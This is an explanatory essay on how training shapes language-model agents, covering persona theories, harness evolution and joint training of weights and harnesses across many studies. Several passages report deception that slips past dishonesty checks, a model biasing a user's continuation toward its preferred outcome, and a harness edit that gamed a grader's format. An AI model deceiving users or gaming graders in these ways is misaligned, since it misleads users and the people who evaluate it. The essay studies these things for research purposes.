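The router selects which character the network simulates. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies about them. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever they come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies, and a developer who checked only the characters for dishonesty would miss it.

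An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests the idea that only the Assistant has preferences. In the prompt, a user said they would flip a coin and ask for a solution to a harmless probability problem if it landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the pretrained network it was built from typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

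This counts against the view that the trained network is still a pure predictor of text, but it does not show that there is a second agent behind the Assistant. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. The network may also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

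The choice between the operating-system view and the shoggoth view matters for the training criterion. On the operating-system view, the agent is a character, and the network is closer to the physics of the world the character lives in. On the shoggoth view, the network is the agent and the character is part of its behaviour. Gradient descent updates the same weights in either case, so we could not determine which view is correct even from a complete record of the updates.

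### What would count against personas

Some trained agents do not depend on characters. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples. Marks and colleagues accept that enough reinforcement learning could produce this kind of agency in language models too, especially in settings far from human experience, such as running many factories from raw sensor data. They say the persona view did not noticeably lose predictive power in 2025, when developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but they are unsure whether this will last.

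A goal or strategy would be evidence against the view if training made it common, it carried over to new tasks, and it resembled no person, fictional figure or AI system in the pretraining data. Reasoning that humans can't read would be weaker evidence, because the network might use it to work out what the Assistant should say. A new skill, such as solving chess puzzles, would not refute the view, because a character can learn new skills.

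The growing sensitivity to graders in Højmark and colleagues' checkpoints may come from a persona learned in pretraining. An ordinary helpful person asked for an odd number wouldn't answer 4 because of a stray note about grading. But pretraining data include many descriptions of AI systems that pursue reward at any cost, and a model that has learned it is an AI may imitate them. Turner gives this as one reason to take reward optimization more seriously now.

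The persona view predicts very little if its defenders can explain any behavior by finding a suitable character after the fact. One test would be to pretrain a model on data without descriptions of reward-seeking AI and then give it the same reinforcement learning. If the grader gap still grew, the growth would be hard to attribute to a character from the pretraining data.

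## Training the harness together with the weights

Patterns and personas are smaller than a set of weights, but training can also optimize a larger unit, the weights together with the harness. In nearly every training run described so far, the harness stayed as its programmers wrote it. Developers can also use graded outcomes to improve its prompts, tools and control code.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes this problem as maximizing J(M, H), the expected score of a model M in a harness H, by revising H while M stays fixed. Ordinary training maximizes the same kind of score by changing the weights while the harness stays fixed. Gradient descent can't revise a harness, because a score has no derivative with respect to a line of code. Instead, a language model reads the records of past attempts and proposes an edit. Ordinary software then runs the agent with and without the edit and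 keeps the better version. This is usually called harness evolution.

In the earlier example of the file viewer that cut files short, gradient descent trained the model to work around the viewer from the command line. Harness evolution might instead replace the viewer with one that can show later pages, because most attempts never reached the faulty function. Either change would raise the pass rate, but the second leaves the weights unchanged.

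### Searching over code with frozen weights

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness from small programs, each attached to one of eight moments in the agent's loop, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns. Each program must return the same type of event it receives, so the system can add, replace or remove one without breaking the connections between the others. A "meta-agent", Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the experiments, summarizes the records of past attempts, then plans, writes and criticizes changes. Fixed code makes the final decision on each change and rejects any that makes a previously solved task fail.

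HarnessX describes this as reinforcement learning with code in place of numbers. The harness is part of the state, an edit is an action, and the procedure that chooses edits is the policy. Under this description, the learner is the meta-agent that edits the harness.

Evolution improved 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved most, from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are biased upward because they come from the best round of each run, measured on the same tasks that guided the edits.

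The failures resemble those of ordinary training even though no weights changed. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, one accepted edit raised a model's score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the new passes came from better retrieval, but some came from a new tool that exploited regularities in the format that the grader accepted. This is reward hacking, which someone could find by reading the harness but could miss completely by testing only the model.

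On a customer-service benchmark, the meta-agent added a reminder to the harness in each of five rounds. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the later reminders conflicted with the earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The check for regressions missed the gradual damage because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts passed.

Sometimes no single harness was good enough. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, the score with a single harness peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth. When the system could keep several versions of the harness and send each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, the score reached 87.4% and stayed there. If the model and harness together count as the agent, this system could be either several agents with the same weights or one agent that also includes the router.

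### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

*Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a looser search. Its proposer, a coding agent, can read the code, scores and execution records of every harness tried so far and build on any of them. It gets results only from a "search set" of tasks, not from the test set.

Hiding the test tasks while a harness evolves keeps the measurement honest but doesn't ensure that the harness generalizes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolution, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for testing. The evolved harnesses averaged 63.2% on the test tasks, the same as the initial harness. *TransHarness* (2026) reports a comparison in which a harness evolved with the Meta-Harness method scored 69.0%, below the initial harness's 73.2%.

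A higher score can also come from spending more computing time on each task. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the gains of three evolution methods, across 11 models, into overfitting to the benchmark, extra computing at test time, and a remainder that may be a general improvement. Overfitting and extra computing explain a substantial share of the gains. One possible remedy is to make every edit useful for many kinds of work, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries this by drawing each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields.

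Harness evolution optimizes the harness, but often for a particular set of tasks. Weights can also overfit, so this is no reason to exclude the harness from the agent. The risk of overfitting does make a large gain hard to trust without a separate test.

### Writing an update and benefiting from it

Harness evolution uses a model in two roles, one that writes updates and one that works with them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the two roles separately. They define the agent as a pair (f, Hₜ), where f is a fixed model and Hₜ is the harness after t updates. The updates changed skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories. The agent attempted each task before records of that attempt could influence the harness, so the scores do not reflect memorized answers.

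The choice of model to write the skills mattered little. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest writer, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, which tests how well agents work with instruction files. For one data-processing task, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised an Opus agent's score from 0.67 to 1.

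The choice of model to solve the tasks mattered much more, as these pass rates and gains show:

| Model solving the tasks | SWE-bench Verified, before | Gain | SkillsBench, before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | +4.4 | 0.0% | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | +19.3 | 4.7% | +1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | +15.8 | 0.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | +2.4 | 5.8% | +15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | +2.8 | 24.4% | +3.5 |
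| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | +2.6 | 25.6% | +5.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of medium ability benefit most. The SWE-bench figures fit this conclusion better than the SkillsBench figures, since the weakest model on SkillsBench gained as much as the strongest there. Each gain is the best of three results with different writers, so all the gains are somewhat too high.

Their diagnosis of the weak models is more convincing. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its SkillsBench attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed the instructions in 14% of attempts, as rated by a judge model, compared with 76% for Opus. It also followed them less closely as an attempt went on. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of attempts, so loading alone was not enough.

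A harness's value depends on the weights it is paired with, which is a reason to optimize the two together. For example, a note saying "run the date tests with the clock set to UTC" may fix one agent but do nothing for another whose weights never lead it to open the file containing the note.

### A model and its tools, trained in turn

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAdapt-RL, a method for training a coding agent's harness together with its weights. It trains Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,058 repair tasks while two larger models, called teachers, work on the harness.

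The first teacher, GLM-5.3-Flash, compares two of the model's attempts at a task and writes a short skill to help with that task. These skills exist only during training. The second teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, looks for problems that recur across tasks, then designs and codes new tools and hooks, and nobody edits its code by hand. A hook is code that runs at a set moment in the loop and can add a message to the context, such as a warning that few turns remain.

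Training runs for two epochs over the training tasks. Each epoch begins with up to five rounds in which the teacher may propose a change to the harness. The current model attempts each of the same 46 tasks four times with the old harness and four times with the new one. The trainer then keeps the winning harness, collects fresh attempts and updates the weights. After these rounds, the tools and hooks stay fixed until the next epoch.

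A change is kept only if it raises the pass rate or the "trainable rate" and lowers neither. The trainable rate is the share of attempts that GRPO can learn from. It excludes attempts that ran out of turns or context. It also excludes attempts at tasks where the remaining attempts all passed or all failed, because GRPO then has no difference in outcomes to compare.

Suppose two of four attempts at the date-parser bug pass, and three of four at a second bug. The pass rate is 5/8, and all eight attempts are trainable. If a better search tool lets all four attempts at the second bug pass, the pass rate rises to 6/8 but the trainable rate falls to 4/8, so the rule rejects the tool. Similarly, in the experiment, a hook that prompted the model to review its patch raised the pass rate by 2.7% relative to its previous value but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%. The trainer rejected the hook, then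 accepted a later version that came with a tool for viewing the edits.

The trainer accepted six of nine proposals, but the acceptance rule does not test whether an improvement could be due to chance. One accepted change raised the pass rate by 3.5%. With 184 attempts on each side of the comparison, that is at most six more successes.

The final harness had eight tools and five hooks in addition to the ordinary command line. Tang and colleagues tested it on three sets of software bugs, SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, and compared it with other ways of training the same model. No version had skills or teachers at test time. The scores below are averages over the three sets:

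| Training | Harness in training and testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base | 31.1% |
| GRPO alone | Base | 35.3% |
| GRPO alone | OpenHands, designed by people | 39.0% |
| GRPO with skills | Base | 38.3% |
| GRPO with skills | Evolved before training, then fixed | 41.7% |
| GRPO with skills | Evolved in the first epoch, then fixed | 41.9% |
| GRPO with skills | Evolved in both epochs | 44.9% |

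Plain GRPO trained on twice as many attempts as the other methods, so a lack of training data does not explain its lower score. The full method used slightly more attempts in total than plain GRPO, 18,056 against 16,928, if those used to write skills and compare harnesses are included. It also used computing to run the teachers. Tang and colleagues trained each version once. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test tasks but not between training runs, so a second run could shrink or widen the full method's three-point lead over the harness fixed after one epoch.

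A second round of harness evolution could help because the model ran fewer tests as training went on. With the first epoch's harness, the average fell from 2.83 test runs per attempt early in the first epoch to 1.21 early in the second, even though the harness had a testing tool and reminders. In response, the teacher changed the tool that prepares a patch to run related tests automatically, and added a hook that reports any failures.

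This resembles the earlier calculation in which automatic tests removed the pressure on the weights to learn a habit of testing. Here the habit was already fading during training, even with plain GRPO, and the harness took over part of the testing. The decline could not have shown up in a search that used only the untrained model, which may be why evolving the harness before training worked less well.

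Once a good harness exists, however, a new model can use it from the start. Tang and colleagues froze the final harness and trained a fresh copy of the base model in it with skills. The new agent came within one point of the original on every benchmark. The weights and harness did not need to develop together, although discovering which tools would help during the search had required a model in training.

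### Why near-answer hints did harm

The skills in the full method describe a mechanism, such as "code that reads the first character of a string needs a separate case for an empty one". They leave out file names, function names and code. Tang and colleagues also tried near-answer hints, which would name the date parser's file and function and give the exact edit.

Models passed far more training tasks with these hints but learned less. Once the hints were removed, the average score was 32.7%, below the 35.3% of plain GRPO and only a little above the untrained model. With mechanism-level skills and the same base harness, the average was 38.3%. With a third kind of guidance, a bank of general repair advice, it was 34.1%.

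One cause is that the hints made many tasks too easy to learn from. All four attempts passed in 27.5% of groups with hints and 13.8% of groups with mechanism-level skills. Attempts were split between passes and failures in 39.0% of groups with hints and 46.5% of groups with mechanism-level skills.

The hints also removed much of the work the model would later have to do alone. Attempts with hints used 40.8% fewer tokens than attempts in plain GRPO, while attempts with mechanism-level skills used only 14.5% fewer. If the context already names the faulty function, a successful attempt contains little searching for GRPO to reinforce. The policy gradient makes the right edit more probable in contexts that contain the answer, but nothing ensures that the improvement carries over to contexts without it. This explanation is plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not isolate it, and shorter attempts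 can also mean less wasted effort.

The model loses a useful skill when a hint used in training is later removed. Inoculation prompts, described in the previous section, use the same gap between training and use to keep an unwanted trait from spreading, by including an instruction during training and removing it afterward.

### How much of the gain is in the weights

Tang and colleagues also separated the trained weights from the evolved harness. Without changing the weights, they replaced the final tools and hooks with the base harness. The score fell by 4.8 points on Verified, 7.7 on Multilingual and 4.7 on Pro. They ran the same comparison on the model that had trained with skills in the base harness. The averages over the three benchmarks are:

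| Weights trained with | Tested in the base harness | Tested in the evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and the base harness | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Skills and the evolving harness | 39.1% | 44.9% |

The bottom-right agent scores 6.6 points more than the top-left one. Changing only the harness adds 3.2 points, and changing only the weights adds about 0.9, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The other 2.5 points appear only when the weights run with the harness they developed with.

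The last 2.5 points are better evidence for treating the weights and the harness as a unit than the overall score is. They can't be assigned to either one, because neither produces them without the other. The 3.2 points could belong to a good set of tools that an agent happens to use. The skills, however, were part of the harness during training, but their benefit remained after they were removed, so it must be in the weights.

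### Guidance for failures that persist

Having the harness correct a mistake would be wasteful if the model was about to stop making it anyway. In *MODHARNESS-RL*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to predict which mistakes will last. Their system stores an attempt as labelled blocks, such as reasoning, tool calls and results, and runs two kinds of program on these blocks before each turn.

A compression program determines how earlier turns are presented. One example replaces old file contents of 1,000 characters or more with a digest that keeps the imports, definitions, and first and last lines. In one attempt, this cut the earlier tool output from 5,626 characters to 2,809. A steering program adds short guidance when a condition holds. For example, if the model is viewing only one function, the program can add a reminder to check nearby definitions before submitting. GPT-5-mini writes the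 programs, but running them requires no model call.

Because each steering condition is a program, the system can run it on all the attempts stored since training began. This replay test measures how often the mistake occurred at each step of training. Suppose the condition is "submits a date-parser patch without testing it". If the rate has fallen from 40% to 25% to 10%, a judge model withholds the guidance and lets training correct the mistake. If the rate has stayed around 40%, the judge approves the guidance, and if the trend is unclear, it postpones the decision. The system installs approved guidance only if it also improves the score on a separate set of training tasks.

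He and colleagues checked two of the judge's decisions about whether to intervene when attempts ended without a submitted answer. For each decision, they continued training both with and without the guidance. Where the judge had intervened, the guidance made the failure less common. Where it had not, the failure kept becoming less common without guidance. Two cases are too few to show how often the judge is right.

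The main test, CodeSearch, asks a model to name the file, module and function or method that a bug fix should change. Scores run from 0 to 1. He and colleagues used two models and two limits on how much history the model could read. These are the results for different ways of combining harness and training:

| Method | 4B, short history | 8B, short history | 4B, long history | 8B, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
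| Fixed base harness | 0.303 | 0.333 | 0.361 | 0.403 |
| Train the model, then the harness | 0.344 | 0.395 | 0.290 | 0.444 |
| Evolve the harness, then train the model | 0.341 | 0.381 | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| Both together, without the judge | 0.356 | 0.377 | 0.376 | 0.411 |
| Both together, refitting compression | 0.336 | 0.279 | 0.360 | 0.398 |
| Full method | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.460 |

The full method fits the compression program once, before training, and then changes only the steering. It is best in every column, although some of its leads are small. Refitting compression every ten steps was worse in all four settings. In three of them, it was also slightly or clearly worse than never changing the harness.

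This seems to conflict with Tang et al.'s finding that a changing harness is better. The results probably differ because the two studies change different parts of the harness. A new tool affects the turns in which the model calls it, and steering adds a sentence when its condition holds. A new compression program, however, can rewrite the history in every later turn, so the policy has to act in contexts unlike those it trained on. He et al. also attribute their result to the need for a stable context, but they did not test other explanations, such as a poor choice of replacement programs.

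### Comparing attempts from different harnesses

If the harness and the weights both keep changing, the trainer has to decide which attempts GRPO should compare. Tang and colleagues update the weights on attempts from one version of the harness at a time. In a second experiment, the HarnessX team pooled attempts at the same task from several recent versions, so that the same attempts could guide both harness edits and weight updates.

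Evolving the harness alone gave Qwen3.5-9B a best score of 37.4% on GAIA and 49.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training the weights together with the harness raised these scores to 41.7% and 54.0%. The experiment didn't test training the weights alone, so it doesn't establish that the two processes help each other.

Pooling attempts from different harnesses also makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. Suppose four attempts at the date-parser bug fail with the old file viewer and four pass with a new one. The average reward is 0.5, so every action in the passing attempts gets a positive advantage and every action in the failing ones a negative advantage. But the viewer may account for the whole difference, and within each harness there is no evidence that any action was better than another. Like other misplaced credit, this mainly adds noise. HarnessX presents the contrast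 as useful because it exposes the model to a wider range of strategies.

### The optimized pair as the agent

Tang and colleagues write the deployed agent as (θ_T, H_T), the final weights and the final harness. For their system, this pair fits the training criterion better than the weights alone, because both parts changed in response to test results and the agent performs best when they are used together. The usual objection to including the harness, that training never changes it, doesn't apply to this system.

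The different aims of the two processes are a bigger problem than the use of two processes. People often solve a single problem with two sets of unknowns by adjusting one set, then the other. But here, a change that made the agent solve more bugs could fail the acceptance rule because it left GRPO with fewer useful comparisons. The rule therefore selected a harness partly for how well it supported training, which has no value once training is over.

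The criterion also places only some parts of the harness inside the agent. The tool that prepares patches is inside because the teacher wrote and revised it. The command line and the main loop are outside because they came with the base harness and never changed. In *MODHARNESS-RL*, the compression and steering programs would be inside, but the set of tools would be outside. An engineer would find this division useless, since the evolved tools cannot run without the loop.

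When harness evolution keeps the weights frozen, it optimizes only prompts and code. Taken literally, the criterion would then imply that the agent contains no model and that Claude or GPT is part of its environment. Counting the earlier training run that optimized the weights would bring the model back into the agent. But engineers who tune a harness by hand also try changes and keep those that raise the score. If their work counts too, the OpenHands harness belongs to the agent as much as the teacher's tools do, and the criterion covers anything that someone improved by testing it.

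The teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more clearly outside the agent. It found that the model was testing less and wrote code to compensate, but neither process optimized the teacher, and the deployed agent runs without it. Excluding the teacher matters in practice because the full training system could detect its recurring mistakes and build tools to correct them, while the model and harness that users receive cannot. If they start to mishandle dates in a new kind of repository, their tools will stay the same until someone restarts the search. Evidence that the training system adapts should therefore not be used to predict that the product will.

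## Moving a trained model to a different harness

Tang and colleagues' agent scored about 5 to 8 points lower when they removed the tools that had evolved with it. Replacing the whole harness is a broader test of whether training joins the weights and the harness into one agent. If it does, weights moved to a different harness should lose some of what training added, whereas they should keep it if training improves only the weights.

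A lower score after the move doesn't prove that the gain from training was lost, because some harnesses are worse for every model. Suppose training in harness A raises the date-parser agent's success rate on similar bugs from 30% to 40%, but the trained model solves only 30% in harness B. If the untrained model solves 20% in B, the whole 10-point gain carried over and B is a worse harness, but if the untrained model also solves 30% in B, none of the gain carried over. Measuring how much carried over therefore requires comparing the trained and untrained weights in the new harness.

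If a model loses its gains from training when it moves to a different harness, the loss shows that its skill depended on the old harness. That is a weaker claim than that the model and harness form one agent. A programmer who switches to an unfamiliar editor also works worse for a while, but we don't conclude that the old editor was part of the programmer.

### Coding agents in several harnesses

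Polar's experiments come close to this test. Xu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-weight model on the same 293 tasks in four coding harnesses, one at a time, and tested each trained version on SWE-bench Verified in its own harness:

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
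| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

Each trained version was tested only in the harness it was trained in, so these figures don't measure transfer. They do hint at what the model learned. If it had mainly learned to repair bugs, the four gains should be similar, but the gain in Codex is far larger than the others. The untrained model didn't know Codex's tool formats, so most of the 22.6 points probably came from learning to operate Codex. Even after training, the model solved fewer bugs there than the untrained model solved in Qwen Code. Testing the Codex-trained model in Pi would show how much it had learned about repairing bugs.

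Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did make this kind of swap in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They used GRPO to train a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, collected in four harnesses. They then tested the model in those four and in a fifth, minimal harness that it had never trained in.

The two trained versions differed only in how the advantage was calculated. The first compared each attempt with others in the same harness, and the second pooled attempts from all four. Across the training harnesses, the first version gained an average of 0.48 points and the second 0.77. In the new harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

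This result is weak evidence of a failure to transfer, because there was very little to transfer. The confidence interval for the 0.77-point gain includes zero, and the model performed poorly in every harness, with average success rates from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands. Le and colleagues didn't train a model in a single harness for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether training in several harnesses helped.

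The comparison of the two versions is relevant to the HarnessX proposal to pool attempts from different harnesses. Pooling gave every attempt a nonzero advantage, whereas comparing attempts separately within each harness left 55.1% of them with zero advantage. Yet over three pairs of training runs, pooling improved the score in the new harness by only 0.16 points (95% interval −0.41 to +0.72). Some of the additional signal may have reflected which harness produced an attempt rather than how good the attempt was, because a simple classifier could guess the harness from the pooled advantage alone slightly better than chance.

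Le and colleagues also compared how often the models took actions such as searching, editing and testing, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The divergence ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 when the same model ran in two harnesses, but never exceeded 0.003 between models before and after reinforcement learning in the same harness. Someone who identified agents by their turn-by-turn behaviour would have to conclude that changing the harness altered the agent far more than training did. However, some of the difference between harnesses arises simply because they offer different tools, and stronger training would presumably have changed the behaviour more.

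### Changing the tools after training

Renaming the tools is a smaller change than replacing the harness. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in a version of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They trained models in three harnesses. The simplest gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also listed the tools that would work at each step. The richest added detailed explanations of the tools and a description of what the agent was carrying.

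After training, the experiment changed how the agent had to call the tools, but not what it could do or which tasks it faced. The mild version renamed tools, so "Go" became "NavigateTo". The stronger version also merged the 13 tools into 5, so moving to a drawer required a general "ReceptacleControl" tool with "navigate_to" as one of its settings. The instructions described the new tools, and a call in the old format produced only an error message.

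With the original tools, models trained in the plainest harness did about as well as models trained in an informative one. Under the stronger change, the performance of models trained in the plainest harness dropped drastically, while those trained in informative harnesses adapted well. The models had learned different skills despite their similar original scores, probably because a model trained with the list learns to look up the available tools, while a model trained without it memorizes their names.

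Adding the informative harness after training in the plainest one worked less well than using it throughout. This is some support for treating the policy and the harness as a pair, because the policy benefited less from help it hadn't learned to use. But the list in these experiments came from the simulator's own rules, and nobody could write an equivalent for a coding agent with an unrestricted command line.

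The opposite case is a model that trains with such a list and then has to work without it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. In the environment where they had trained, scores rose by an average of 51 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 41 points for a 7-billion-weight model. In the other four, both models gained a little over 3 points on average.

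Training on BabyAI, a small grid world, gave the worst result. The 7-billion-weight model's score on WebShop, the simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 before training to 10.25 after. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list and had become worse at planning over many steps.

The paper's figures make this explanation doubtful. Neither environment supplies a list at every step, so dependence on the list should have hurt both models in both places. But the smaller model, which had the same training, improved on WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36. In ALFWorld, the pattern was reversed: the smaller model fell from 13.19 to 4.50 and the larger one rose slightly. The tasks and the knowledge they require changed along with the interface, and any of these could be responsible.

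Xi and colleagues also took a 7-billion-weight model trained on WebShop and trained it again on TextCraft, a crafting game. It scored 82.50 on TextCraft, compared with 80.88 for a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Weights adapted to one environment can therefore adapt to a second without losing much performance on the first, although longer sequences of training did cause some forgetting. This makes a drop in performance after a move weaker evidence that the weights are permanently tied to their old surroundings.

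### Training the weights to do the harness's work

Researchers can also try to make a model keep a skill when its harness is removed. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) first evolved a specialized harness for each of three kinds of work. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to work without the specialized harnesses, using only a minimal one with a single command-line tool.

Successful attempts recorded in the specialized harness are unsuitable for the model to imitate because they contain calls to tools that the minimal harness lacks. Ye and colleagues therefore rewrote each specialized harness as private notes for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller model worked in the minimal harness, and before the harness executed each reply, the reviewer either approved it or replaced it with a corrected one that used only the command line. The training data contained the accepted replies and their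 results, without the discussion that led to them.

In the date-parser example, the specialized harness might run the tests whenever the model tries to submit. The reviewer would instead replace a premature submission with a command that runs the tests. After enough examples, the model should write that command itself, with no reviewer present. These are the success rates on new tasks:

| Task | Untrained, minimal harness | Untrained, specialized harness | Trained, minimal harness |
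|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using several simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Finding the starting materials for a chemical | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model's small lead over the specialized harness could be chance, since each test ran only once, on 100 spreadsheet tasks, 100 chemistry tasks and 168 app tasks scored in groups of three. The 21-point improvement over the untrained model in the same minimal harness is much too large to be chance. These results come from models trained separately for each kind of work. A single model trained on all three averaged 35.8%.

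Ye and colleagues also identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model had shown only with the specialized harness. The trained model showed them without that harness in 82.3% of cases on average. For example, it always inspected a spreadsheet before editing it, but fetched every page of a long result in only 21 of 53 cases. In chemistry, where the specialized harness also supplied knowledge about reactions, the trained model did not catch up. They conclude that procedures are easier to train into the weights than specialist knowledge.

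Several comparisons on the chemistry tasks show that the improvement came from the harness's guidance. Training on the reviewer model's own attempts in the minimal harness left the score at 12%, and corrections from a reviewer without the notes gave 11%. A reviewer that knew the right answers guided the model to success on 98.6% of the training tasks, but the trained model scored only 15%. Near-answer hints had a similar effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

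The clearest failure to transfer in any of these studies came from imitation, the obvious method. After Ye and colleagues trained the model on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the specialized harness, its score in the minimal harness fell from 12% to 3%. The model had learned habits that made sense only with the specialized harness's tools, and it kept calling tools that the minimal harness didn't have, often until it ran out of turns.

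### When a trained model still needs the harness

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, used a simpler method on travel-planning tasks. They evolved a harness, collected the model's own best attempts in it and fine-tuned the model on those. This worked without a reviewer, probably because the original and evolved harnesses shared the benchmark's own tools. They then tested both sets of weights in both harnesses, on 72 tasks that neither the evolution nor the training had used:

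| Weights | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| 4B, trained | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| 9B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| 9B, trained | 0.454 | 0.449 |

The evolved harness raised the 4-billion-weight model's score by 0.133 before training and by 0.089 afterwards, so the trained model still depended on it. It raised the 9-billion-weight model's score by 0.119 before training but gave no improvement afterwards. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise, or below 0.05 for comparisons with the untrained 4-billion-weight model in the evolved harness.

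The failures suggest that training brought the larger model up to the harness's score partly by fixing a different problem from the one the harness fixed. On the development tasks, the evolved harness had mainly kept the 9B model from getting stuck in loops, which happened in 17% of attempts instead of 39%, but it hadn't reduced the number of poor plans. Training cut poor plans from 28% to 5% of attempts on the held-out tasks. In the smaller model, training did reproduce much of the harness's effect, since the model got stuck less and delivered more plans.

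As a control, Tian and colleagues trained another copy of the 9B model on the same attempts, but with the replies shuffled so that they no longer matched their contexts. That copy scored 0.227 below the untrained model on the held-out tasks, so the improvement depended on the content of the attempts and not on fine-tuning alone. This is a weak control, though, because learning to give irrelevant replies should harm almost any agent. It also doesn't test whether training on the model's best attempts in the original harness would have helped as much. Ye and colleagues report a comparison closer to this for spreadsheets and simulated apps, in which training a model on its own successful attempts worked substantially less well than Harness-Zero, even with twice as many attempts to choose from.

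The method failed on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks. Harness evolution raised the 9B model's score on new tasks from 0.256 to 0.344, but fine-tuning on successful attempts from the evolved harness didn't improve the model in either harness. Much of the gain during development came from one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the context instead of one. Tian and colleagues conclude that gains can move into the weights when they come from changing what the model writes, but not when they come from changing what it sees.

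That rule is plausible but needs a qualification. A model can learn to fetch missing information if it has another way to get it. In the earlier example, the file viewer stopped at line 200, and the model learned to print the rest of the file from the command line. Training can't teach a model to read a page that is no longer in its context and that it can't reopen.

### The same behaviour inside and outside the weights

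Harness-Zero moved habits such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it from the harness into the weights. This moved the habits from the environment into the agent if the agent is the weights, but only from one part of the agent to another if the agent is the whole system. The test results fit both descriptions equally well.

If the agent included whatever can move into the weights, and the environment included whatever can't, such as access to the second web page, the boundary between them still wouldn't be fixed. It would depend on the model's size, because in Tian and colleagues' results the same method made the evolved harness redundant for the larger model but not for the smaller one. It would also move whenever someone found a better training method.

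Whether a habit is in the weights or the harness still matters in practice. A model trained to run the tests may run them even in projects where they are slow or dangerous. But a model with its habits in the weights doesn't need long instructions and tool descriptions on every call. Ye and colleagues' trained model read 27% to 87% less text per task than the untrained model did in the specialized harness.

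### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a recent example of one model tested in two harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in a "provider adapter" harness, at about $19,000.

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, explains that OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,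 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness of the time, which discarded its reasoning after each action.

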